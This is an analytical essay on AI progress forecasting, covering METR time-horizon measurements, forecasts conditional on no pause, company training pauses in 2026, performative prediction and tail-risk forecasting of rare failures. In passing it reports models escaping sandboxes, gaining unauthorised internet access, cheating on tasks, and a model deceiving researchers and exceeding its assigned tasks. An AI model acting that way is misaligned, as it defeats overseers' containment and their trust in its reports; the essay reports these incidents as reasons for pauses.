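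A METR researcher replied that the record goes back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that only the linear shape and a slightly accelerating power law would fit all of it well. The author refitted the curves with the older models included, and the four shapes still predicted about equally well. But the models from before Claude 3.5 Sonnet added a visible kink that no single smooth curve followed closely.

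The reanalysis shows that the models released since 2024 are too few, and their horizons too uncertain, to tell whether growth is still accelerating. It is not evidence against a break in 2024, because the author did not test a fit of two lines with a breakpoint, which they thought would match METR's original charts better than one line.

The two sides also disagreed about horizons at 80 per cent reliability, which the reanalysis put at roughly a tenth of METR's figures. Its author first explained the difference by saying that METR considers only tasks of typical difficulty for their length, leaving out the unusually hard ones that pull the success rate down. He withdrew that explanation after METR's staff answered that their curves already reflect every task of a given length. A statistician who works with METR got 80 per cent horizons about twice as long as METR's from a similar model.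 He suspected that the gap came from tasks whose length METR had estimated without timing anyone.

For a trend forecast, this dispute matters less than the shape of the curve. If METR's horizons were ten times too long throughout, the slope would be the same, and every milestone would come about 14 months later at a doubling time of 4.3 months.

### Progress or measurement

Part of the apparent speed-up came from a change in METR's test. In January 2026, METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, which cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131 and the doubling time since 2024 from 109 to 89. Both fell by about a fifth, although the models had not changed. The new test lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 per cent, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different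 mix of difficulty and considers them an improvement.

A correction in March 2026 worked in the opposite direction. METR estimates a model's horizon by fitting a curve to its success rate on tasks of different lengths. A term in the calculation had made these curves too shallow, which raised the 50 per cent horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. METR found that removing the term cut recent horizons by up to 20 per cent, or about a third of a doubling. A cut of that size at the end of a two-year record would lengthen an 89-day doubling time only to about 92 days, so the error cannot explain the acceleration.

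The shortage of long tasks is a more serious problem. None of METR's tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, so the best models succeed at most of them and a few tasks can change the result. METR's analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 shows how much the result depends on choices that could reasonably have been made differently.

| How METR analyses Claude Opus 4.6 | Horizon at 50% |
|---|---|
| Standard method, after the March correction | 12 hours |
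| Every attempt at a task under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 hours |
| Adjusted for errors in the task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Unpublished tasks only | 7.2 hours |
| Unpublished tasks only, adjusted for errors in the task lengths | 5.3 hours |

In the second row, giving the model credit for more successes surprisingly shortens its horizon. The fitted curve assumes that a capable model almost never fails a very short task. When the model occasionally does, the whole curve flattens and crosses 50 per cent at a longer task length. Counting those failures as successes reverses the effect. The top and bottom rows differ by a little more than one doubling, or about five months of progress at the pace since 2023. METR regards its adjustment for task lengths as very uncertain and offers it only as a guide to the size of the problem.

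People had completed only 5 of METR's 31 longest tasks under timed conditions. METR estimated the lengths of the rest and calculates that 80 per cent of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. Writing for METR, one of the original study's main authors reports a colleague's concern that a systematic error in these estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

A simple calculation supports the concern. Suppose the longest tasks take half as long as METR thinks, and this error doubles the measured horizon of Opus 4.5 but does not affect Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. True growth between the two models is then 1.4 doublings instead of 2.4, and the doubling time rises from 113 days to 193, almost exactly the long-run figure. The same error would hardly affect the trend since 2019, which covers about 13 doublings. METR's long-run slope is therefore much more reliable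 than any recent change in it.

Cheating also makes the trend harder to measure. METR's time-horizon estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol range from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scores attempts in which the model cheated. That gap is more than four and a half doublings, or well over a year and a half of progress at the pace since 2023. An estimate this uncertain can't help forecasters tell a faster trend from a slower one.

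The Epoch index, which draws on many other benchmarks, also accelerated. Epoch dates a similar change in METR's horizons to October 2024, with a speed-up of 40 per cent. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that the two measures may agree because they share a flaw. Researchers design benchmarks with current models in mind, which could make both measures speed up artificially. The spacing of points on the index also depends on modelling assumptions, much as the gap between IQ scores of 115 and 130 need not equal the gap between 85 and 100.

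The objection shows that the two measures are not independent evidence, but it does not identify a flaw that would have appeared in 2024. It is more convincing as a reason to doubt that all capabilities accelerated. Both measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, and Epoch itself warns that progress on harder-to-check tasks may not have sped up in the same way.

### Why the faster pace might be temporary

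Several changes in how companies build AI came within a few months of each other in 2024, so Epoch's comparison cannot separate their effects. Models began to write out long chains of reasoning, and companies used more compute to run each model. Companies also relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success.

Reinforcement learning suggests a reason to expect a slowdown. At first it used a tiny share of training compute, so a company could increase it many times over at little cost. Suppose total training compute grows fourfold a year, and reinforcement learning's share goes from 1 per cent to 10 per cent, then to 50 per cent, and stays there.

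| Year | Share at the end of the year | Growth in total compute | Growth in compute for reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 4-fold | 40-fold |
| Second | 50% | 4-fold | 20-fold |
| Third | 50% | 4-fold | 4-fold |

If the extra progress came from the rapid growth in the last column, it should fade in the third year. Companies may have been approaching this point by mid-2025. According to Epoch AI's compute notes, reinforcement learning used about 10 per cent as much compute as initial training for o3. xAI's slide at the Grok 4 launch three months later implied that the two stages used equal amounts for that model.

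Plotting time horizons against total compute shows a change in how horizons respond to compute. Plotting them against reinforcement learning compute might instead show that the response has not changed and that this input was growing unusually fast. In that case, the trend will slow when the input's growth does, even if spending is not cut.

One forecast from early 2026 reached that conclusion, predicting that growth in models' time horizons would slow during 2026 and that the doubling time would return to about seven months by 2027. After two years of doubling every 3.5 months, horizons would remain about ten times as long as the old trend implied. This would be a structural break with a lasting change in level but a temporary change in slope.

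### What happened in 2026

Time horizons at first grew faster than the 2019 to 2025 trend predicted. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member calculated that this trend would bring the longest horizon to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours by March, and Globaia puts the best model in April at roughly 17. By February, the staff member already considered their January forecasts for the year much too conservative.

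METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so later measurements cannot show whether growth slowed in the second half of the year, as the forecast required.

Cybersecurity data are a partial substitute. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has revised its doubling times for the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, and in May 2026 the newest models were above its earlier trend. It also estimated that METR's time horizon at 80 per cent reliability was doubling every 4.2 months. Neither result suggests a return to a seven-month doubling time, though both date from the first half of 2026.

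The most detailed later evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, which concerns only that company. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data and to scores for unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

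The central measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Globaia reports growth of about 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 since. The earlier rate is close to what Epoch found for the best models across all companies after April 2024, so the change at Anthropic would be a second acceleration.

| Estimate of the speed-up since October 2025 | Times the earlier pace |
|---|---|
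| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for that figure | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

The last two rows, from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), show how much the result depends on the analyst. The lowest estimate is almost no acceleration. The figure for all developers could be closer to the truth if Anthropic was behind its competitors in 2025 and has since caught up. But it could be too low if other companies' earlier models were better tuned to benchmarks than to real work, which would make past progress look faster than it was.

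Including unreleased models also changes the result. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single step up with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. Anthropic's earlier estimate, which included fewer internal models, was 1.7. A forecaster outside the company would therefore have detected the change later than METR did, or missed it.

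METR's explanation differs from the one behind the slowdown forecast. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* It guesses that AI assistance to Anthropic's researchers accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, while other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Researchers who used Anthropic's best internal model reported being around 12 times as productive, but METR treated these reports as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

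Infobae also reports two reasons why METR may have overstated the speed-up. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look fast. Outsiders can't check this themselves because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

So far, the forecast of a slowdown during 2026 has little support. The Epoch index stayed on its faster trend, and the best evidence from inside a company points to further acceleration. The forecast's claim about 2027 remains open, and its reasoning about reinforcement learning could still prove right if AI assistance has been hiding the effect.

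Globaia sets out two readings that fit METR's result equally well but lead to very different forecasts for 2027. If Anthropic's pace doubled once and now holds steady, progress in 2027 will equal about two years at the earlier rate. If each improvement in AI speeds up the next, it will equal four to five years, according to a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

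## AI forecasts that assume no pause or new regulation

The AI Futures Project forecasts what will happen if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A pause, or a law that slowed development, would make that assumption false. The group did not state this assumption until August 2026, after publishing forecast dates for more than a year. It explained that its supplementary materials had implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns with non-technical causes, but its authors had not thought much about the question, and some had assumed the opposite.

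Successive forecasts from the AI Futures Project are harder to compare when their policy assumptions are unstated. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave dates for a milestone called Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median, the date by which he thinks the milestone has an even chance of being reached, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The update attached no policy condition to these dates. In August the group moved its forecasts slightly earlier again. The forecasters had new evidence both times, but a forecaster who stopped allowing for a slowdown would also have arrived at an earlier date, even without learning anything new about AI.

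### Compute in the AI Futures Model

As in Whitfill and colleagues' model, capability depends on effective compute, so a company's chips matter for both training and experiments. The main difference is that AI systems gradually take over programming and then the choice of experiments, so research can speed up without more staff.

The AI Futures Project wrote in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) that compute growth may slow in the near future because of limits on chip production, investment and energy. In a reply to a reader, it added that its projections have compute and staff growing more slowly in later years. The phrase "as fast as is technically feasible" therefore allows for compute growth to slow for economic reasons, but excludes a decision to hold AI back.

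Since August, the model has also simulated the training runs of the leading AI system. A company has to train a new system before it can benefit from a better algorithm, and accounting for this lowers the estimated probability of very fast progress after full automation. Simulating training runs also lets the group estimate the effect of policies that reduce the compute available to developers.

A rough calculation shows how the effects of such policies differ. In the model, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points to the Epoch index. If Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 6.5 points per unit of the natural logarithm applies, that number is about 15, which the AI Futures Project treats as a year of progress at the current pace. A rule that halved the size of every training run would then lower the index by 4.5 points, or less than four months of progress.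 Freezing training runs at their present size would have no immediate effect, but the loss would grow every month. Either rule would slow progress more if it also reduced experiments.

The group now estimates the effective compute needed for Automated Coder in three ways, using METR's time horizons, the speed-up that AI gives programmers, and AI companies' revenue. The three methods give similar dates, which the group finds somewhat encouraging. But they all assume no pause or new regulation, so a long pause would make all three dates too early.

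### Dates that answer different questions

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026. Their median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, was 2050. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave 2047. These dates are about 20 years later than Kokotajlo's mid-2028, but much of that gap could come from differences in the questions asked rather than disagreement over the speed of AI progress.

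The institute's definition requires AGI to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, while Automated Coder concerns one occupation at one company. The institute's dates are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, to which the median panellist gave an 80 per cent chance. If the conditional median is 2050, the overall chance of AGI by then is 40 per cent (half of 80 per cent). The unconditional median is later, at the date when the conditional probability reaches 62.5 per cent (0.5 / 0.8). These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of two separate questions.

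Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, has a question about the date of the first general AI system. In late July 2026 the median forecast was October 2032. The question has no policy condition and resolves according to what happens, so forecasters have a reason to allow for a pause if they think one is likely.

| Forecast | Milestone | Condition | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | AI that a company prefers to all its human programmers | None stated | Mid-2028 |
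| Lifland, April 2026 | Same | None stated | Mid-2030 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | AI that passes a fixed set of tests | None | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI better than top professionals in all mainly non-physical work | AGI arrives before 2100 | 2050 |

Both kinds of condition make the forecast dates earlier. One excludes futures in which AGI never comes or comes very late, and the other excludes deliberate slowdowns. Removing them would not make the dates comparable, because each organisation in the table forecasts a different milestone. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date for AGI was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition, a much larger difference than a pause of a few years would make.

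### Averaging over policies

To turn a conditional forecast into an unconditional one, a forecaster lists the policies that might apply, gives each a probability and estimates the chance of the milestone under each. If $M$ is the milestone and $R_i$ are the possible policy regimes, then

$$P(M) = \sum_i P(R_i)\,P(M \mid R_i)$$

The numbers below are invented, and the milestone could be any that might arrive by 2030.

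| Policy regime | Probability | Chance of the milestone by 2030 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deliberate slowdown | 0.5 | 60% | 30 points |
| Compulsory delays between models | 0.3 | 30% | 9 points |
| Enforced halt to large training runs | 0.2 | 5% | 1 point |
| All regimes | 1.0 | | 40% |

The top row happens to match a real forecast by Brendan Halstead, another of the group's authors. He lowered the model's 70 per cent chance of Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60 per cent because the higher figure seemed overconfident. On these numbers, a reader who took 60 per cent as unconditional would overstate the chance by half.

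The average also changes when opinions about politics change. If the probabilities of the three regimes became 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, it would fall from 40 to 31.5 per cent without any news about AI. Median dates cannot always be averaged, because the milestone might never arrive under one of the regimes. In that case, the forecaster can still find the year in which the weighted probability passes 50 per cent.

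Governments are also more likely to restrict AI if it is advancing quickly, which complicates these forecasts. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely. Without restrictions, the chance of reaching the milestone by 2030 is 90 per cent if progress is fast and 30 per cent if it is slow. Restrictions halve both figures, and governments are 80 per cent likely to impose them if progress is fast and 20 per cent likely if it is slow.

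A forecast conditional on no restrictions, in the AI Futures Project's sense, is the average of 90 and 30 per cent, or 60 per cent. With restrictions, the forecast is 30 per cent. Restrictions are as likely as not, but the true overall figure is 40.5 per cent because governments mostly restrict AI in the cases where restrictions would reduce progress most. Simply averaging the two forecasts would give 45 per cent.

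The effect of restrictions would also be hard to infer from the outcome. The milestone arrives in 42 per cent of the futures without restrictions and 39 per cent of those with them. Someone who compared the two figures would conclude that restrictions hardly matter, although they halve the chance in every case. The formula remains correct, but $P(M \mid R_i)$ has to be the chance of the milestone in the futures where regime $i$ actually comes about, which differs from the chance in a simulation that imposes the regime regardless of circumstances.

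### What the companies stopped in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed work for safety reasons in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company stopped for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. At the end of August, Anthropic announced that for several weeks it had paused the riskier environments in which its models practise tasks.

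In September an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company again stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that reinforcement learning and internal use resumed on 1 October. OpenAI also dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch that month. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model had tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks in tests.

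The capability charts in earlier sections plot models against their release dates, and the three kinds of delay affect such a chart differently.

| What stops | Effect on a chart of released models |
|---|---|
| Release | One model appears later or never, and the chart catches up at the next release |
| Training | The next model and those after it appear later, by up to the length of the pause |
| Research | Later models are less capable than they would have been, with no visible gap |

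On the chart, only a release delay is easy to see, and it looks the same as a slow training run. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) covers the arrival of the cancelled model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, the week of Anthropic's stock market debut. The cancelled model would have come out in October, so the cancellation left a gap of two and a half to seven weeks, depending on the planned date. The top score on the Epoch index still jumped in November.

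The training pauses were too short to detect in the time-horizon data, even for a reader who knew their exact dates. At a doubling time of 4.3 months, losing 11 days leaves the time horizon about 6 per cent shorter than it would have been. That difference is much smaller than the spread in METR's estimates for a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, which ranged from 5.3 to 12 hours depending on the method.

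A release chart can also make a capability appear to arrive later than it did. According to dates listed by the AI Futures Project, Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and announced it on 7 April. The model therefore appears on the chart six weeks after it started helping Anthropic's researchers. The February date is the relevant one for a milestone like Automated Coder, which depends on what a company does internally. If companies start holding models back for longer, the chart will flatten even if research does not slow down.

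### From October to December

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that when OpenAI resumed training, it barred the models in training from accessing the internet. This could make it harder to train models on some tasks long after the pause, though no published figure shows by how much.

Anthropic then announced a longer delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Chief executive Dario Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection for the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused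 For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which the delay runs from November to January.

If horizons double every 4.3 months, the direct effect of a six-week delay would be to leave them at most about 20 per cent shorter. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expects it to make up for some of the lost time. Chip deliveries presumably continued too. If Anthropic's computing capacity grew as fast as the world's, at about 3.3-fold a year, it would be 15 per cent larger after six weeks. In this respect, a delay to a training run is much milder than a cut in compute. But Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to security and safety, with more than 100 other employees to follow. These moves slow research, and their effects could outlast the delay.

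Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. The post also gives some evidence that the delay was real. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic kept releasing products in the meantime, including new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November.

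Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research into more capable ones. If it trained such a model every four months, researchers would lack the newest one for about 12 per cent of the time and could use its predecessor instead. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. A 90-day wait would take up about three quarters of a four-month interval and could seriously weaken the feedback loop in which each model helps to build the next. This requirement would be a policy like the one in the second row of the regime table, but it had not become law. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article from early December, reported no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei first called for a slower pace.

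Strictly, the AI Futures Project's condition had already failed, because development in 2026 did not go as fast as it could have. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted under four weeks in total, and Anthropic's planned delay will last about six weeks if it ends in January. If Automated Coder arrives a year later than forecast, the group could blame the pauses, but it would need to show how a few weeks of lost training caused such a long delay.

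### Limits on one country's compute

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. These export controls change China's supply of compute, but may not affect the trend in the world's best models at all while American companies lead. They matter much more for a forecast of how far Chinese models trail. The AI Futures Project guesses that China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute, and cites an analysis that puts Chinese models about 7 months behind on the Epoch index. The controls may also change how much Chinese models improve with more compute, because a shortage of chips gives developers a stronger reason to look for algorithms that need fewer.

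### Forecasts that prompt a response

A published forecast can change what it predicts. If a navigation app forecasts a clear road, drivers who follow its advice may fill the road. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out a theory of such cases. Ordinary statistical theory takes the data as coming from a fixed distribution. In theirs, the distribution $D(\theta)$ depends on the model $\theta$ that the forecaster publishes, and the forecaster's expected loss is

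$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\,[\ell(Z;\theta)]$$

Here $Z$ is the outcome and $\ell$ is the loss, for example the squared error. A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that appear once people have reacted to it. The researchers proved that refitting the model after each reaction leads to a stable one if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

where $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly the data react to a change in the model, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ describe how sharply curved and how smooth the loss is. For half the squared error, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 1.

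Suppose that a forecaster publishes a probability $p$ for a milestone by 2030, and that the chance of a government slowdown is then also $p$, because alarming forecasts lead to action. The chance of the milestone is 60 per cent without a slowdown and 10 per cent with one, so the true chance is

$$0.6(1 - p) + 0.1p = 0.6 - 0.5p$$

A forecaster who ignores policy publishes a figure of 60 per cent, and governments react, which lowers the true chance to 30 per cent. Publishing 30 per cent reassures people and raises the chance to 45 per cent. Publishing 45 per cent lowers it to 37.5, and the revisions settle at 40 per cent, the only figure that remains true after publication. The strength of the government reaction, $\varepsilon$, is 0.5 here, so each error is half the size of the one before. If governments reacted more than twice as strongly, each revision would at first overshoot by more than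 the last.

Publishing 42.5 per cent gives a slightly smaller expected squared error than publishing the stable forecast of 40 per cent, because the higher figure lowers the true chance to 38.75 per cent and makes the outcome a little easier to predict. A forecaster rewarded only for accuracy would have a small incentive to publish a figure that is too high.

There is some evidence that the 2026 calls to slow AI development were responses to forecasts. Axios' *First look* reports that Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario of very rapid progress. The group has since proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040 through a slowdown that the United States and China would verify. If governments adopted that plan, the group's own forecast dates would not come true. Amodei's proposed 60-to-90-day wait also depends on a forecast. Tech Trenches reports that he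 proposed it because AI systems may soon be able to build their own successors, though they can't today.

The actual pauses are weaker examples. OpenAI stopped training because models had escaped their sandboxes, and it dropped GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour in tests. Both decisions were reactions to events. Anthropic's pretraining delay is a better example because no incident prompted it, but six weeks is far too short to falsify a forecast of 2028 or 2030. The companies also may not have acted on forecasts alone. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and start-ups can't.

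Forecasts of rapid progress can also speed it up by helping companies raise money for compute and giving rivals a reason to hurry. thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's race towards superintelligence induces others to race too. Expecting a law could speed progress temporarily, because a developer that foresees limits on large training runs next year has a reason to start one now, much as firms buy equipment before a tax credit lapses. Forecasts have probably contributed to calls for a slowdown so far, but the evidence does not show whether they have slowed AI progress or sped it up overall.

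### Stating conditions or averaging over policies

The AI Futures Project states the condition its forecast assumes because it considers this more informative than trying to account for how likely various slowdowns are. A government considering a pause needs to know what would happen with and without one, and gains little from a forecast that already includes someone else's guess about its decision. In a passage thezvi quotes, Amodei describes the size of AI risk as "something we could change with our actions", and anyone who believes this of their own actions should want a forecast for each option.

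A conditional forecast can also remain correct if governments respond to it. In the example above, the forecaster says 60 per cent if nobody slows development, and that estimate would not become wrong if governments then slowed it. A conditional forecast also doesn't require people who understand AI well to predict what Congress will pass, which they may be poor at judging.

Most readers, however, cannot choose the policy. A school planning its courses or a company planning its hiring has to prepare for whatever happens, so it needs the unconditional forecast of 40 per cent. Readers who see only the conditional 60 per cent will tend to plan for too early a date, just as readers of the EIA's Reference case would have planned for too little renewable energy. An unconditional forecast is also easier to check. If a slowdown occurs, a forecast that assumed none is almost impossible to score, and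 a vague condition makes this worse. Companies never go as fast as is technically feasible, so someone has to decide how much delay excuses an error.

A forecaster can largely satisfy both groups by publishing the whole regime table, so that readers who disagree about politics can substitute their own probabilities and keep the rest. The AI Futures Project can now simulate limits on compute, so it could fill in more than the top row. The probabilities are harder to supply because they require political judgement and may have to change within weeks. In September 2026 alone, the heads of rival AI companies endorsed a slower pace, OpenAI stopped its most advanced training, and the White House settled for a voluntary accord.

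## AI risk forecasts that assume fixed deployment conditions

How much harm an AI model does depends on its capability and on who uses it, what they use it for, which tools it can operate and which safeguards surround it. If these deployment conditions change after a forecaster has estimated the risk, the estimate can be badly wrong even if the model stays the same.

Suppose a developer sorts its queries by setting, meaning a particular combination of users, purposes, tools and safeguards. The expected number of failures is

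$$\text{expected failures} = N\sum_k w_k\,p_k$$

Here $N$ is the number of queries, $w_k$ is the share of queries in setting $k$, and $p_k$ is the failure rate in that setting. The number of queries and their mix form the input path, and the failure rates are the response. A forecaster who multiplies $N$ by a single average failure rate assumes the mix and the rates will stay as they were in the test.

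If a model fails once in every million queries, a forecaster would expect 100 failures in 100 million queries. But 1 per cent of those queries could move to a setting where the model fails once in every ten thousand, perhaps because some users let it act on their email and files. Those million queries would produce 100 failures and the other 99 million would produce 99, so the total would roughly double to 199.

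| What changes | Expected failures |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 |
| The number of queries doubles | 200 |
| 1% of queries move to the riskier setting | 199 |
| 5% of queries move | 595 |
| The developer removes a filter that blocked 90% of failures | 1,000 |
| The developer removes the filter and 1% of queries move | 1,990 |

The last row assumes that the filter worked equally well in both settings. A small test would be unlikely to reveal the change in the mix. A random sample of 10,000 queries taken after the move would include about 100 from the riskier setting, and there would be only a 1 per cent chance that any of those had failed.

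Failure rates change during a model's deployment. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tracked the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in OpenAI's ChatGPT. The median variation during one model's deployment was larger than the median change from one model to the next, though the largest changes came between models. The researchers caution that OpenAI also updated the model's standing instructions during deployments. Those updates also changed the deployment conditions.

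### From a small test to a large deployment

Developers usually test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, but a popular model answers billions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) proposed a way to forecast failures too rare to appear in the test.

The method uses a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that produces ten safe answers in a row may still have an elicitation probability of one in a thousand. Researchers can estimate the elicitation probability by sampling many answers, and they can calculate the probability of a specific answer directly from the model.

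Most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. The researchers therefore forecast $Q(n)$, the level that only one query in $n$ reaches:

$$P\big(p(x) \ge Q(n)\big) = \frac{1}{n}$$

where $p(x)$ is the elicitation probability of query $x$. In a deployment of 100,000 queries, $Q(100{,}000)$ is roughly the highest elicitation probability to expect. A test of 1,000 queries cannot measure this directly, so the researchers extrapolate from the most dangerous queries in the test.

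To do so, they convert each probability into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises as $p$ rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, implies that for many distributions the share of queries above a high score falls exponentially. If $S(\psi)$ is that share, then

$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

with $a$ negative. At the score that one query in $n$ reaches, the share is $1/n$ by definition. Substituting this and converting the score back into a probability gives

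$$-\log Q(n) = e^{b/a}\,n^{1/a}$$

The researchers estimate $a$ and $b$ by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test.

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1 per cent have elicitation probabilities of at least $10^{-6}$ and the top 0.1 per cent have at least $10^{-4}$. Moving from the top 1 in 100 queries to the top 1 in 1,000 is a tenfold increase in $n$, and it reduces the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. The formula implies that each further tenfold increase also reduces it by a third, to 2.7 for 10,000 queries and 1.8 for 100,000. The most dangerous of 100,000 queries would produce the behaviour about once in 60 attempts.

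### How accurate the forecasts were

In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues tested four Claude models on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological subjects. They had a model write 100,000 queries for each subject, then used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the results for 10,000 to 90,000 others. In a separate experiment, they generated 100,000 sets of standing instructions for an AI assistant and measured how likely each set was to make a model choose a misaligned action, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions.

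The table compares their tail method with a simpler one that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. Errors are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Tail method | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among the misuse queries | 1.67 | 2.37 |
| Share of misuse queries above a chosen danger level | 0.80 | 3.66 |
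| Chance of at least one harmful answer to the misuse queries | 1.29 | 2.52 |
| Share of standing instructions that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The tail method was better on every measure, but its forecasts were still off by an average of 1.67 orders of magnitude, a factor of nearly 50. Across all settings, 72 per cent of its forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten, so the remaining 28 per cent must have been off by more than a thousandfold on average. With 900 test queries and 90,000 deployment queries, 86 per cent were within a factor of ten.

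About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high. The simpler method's forecasts were too low 72 per cent of the time.

Most of the misuse results concern the probability of one particular harmful sentence. This probability takes little compute to calculate, but it excludes answers that give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment that counted any answer containing a key term, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. Many of the probabilities in that experiment were much higher, which leaves less room for large errors on a log scale.

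The third row of the table measures a risk that can be high even if no single query is likely to produce a harmful answer. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63 per cent.

All these forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. The researchers ensured this in their experiments by drawing both sets from the same pool. They suggest that developers build tests from past usage or a small trial release, but acknowledge that attackers adapt to a model and that users find new uses for it.

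A change in the mix of queries can affect the worst case more than the average. In the numerical example, the forecast elicitation probability for the most dangerous of 100,000 queries was one in 60. If 1 per cent of the queries move to a new setting, where one in a thousand has an elicitation probability of at least 10 per cent, the deployment will include about 1,000 queries from that setting. The highest probability would then be expected to reach at least 10 per cent, six times the forecast. A test from before the move would contain no queries from the new setting, so the line through its ten highest scores would not help predict their elicitation probabilities.

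### Later tests of the method

Later researchers have extended the method more than they have tested this assumption. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used 30 per cent of 7,725 harmful requests to forecast the worst case in the other 70 per cent. The forecasts were reliable, but the split was random, so both parts had the same mix of requests. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) takes the method beyond language models and trains agents so that their worst failures are easier to forecast. It also splits its training tasks at random.

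*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers more precise estimates of individual probabilities, which could improve a forecast's input data. That would reduce errors from small samples, but not errors from changes in how the models are used.

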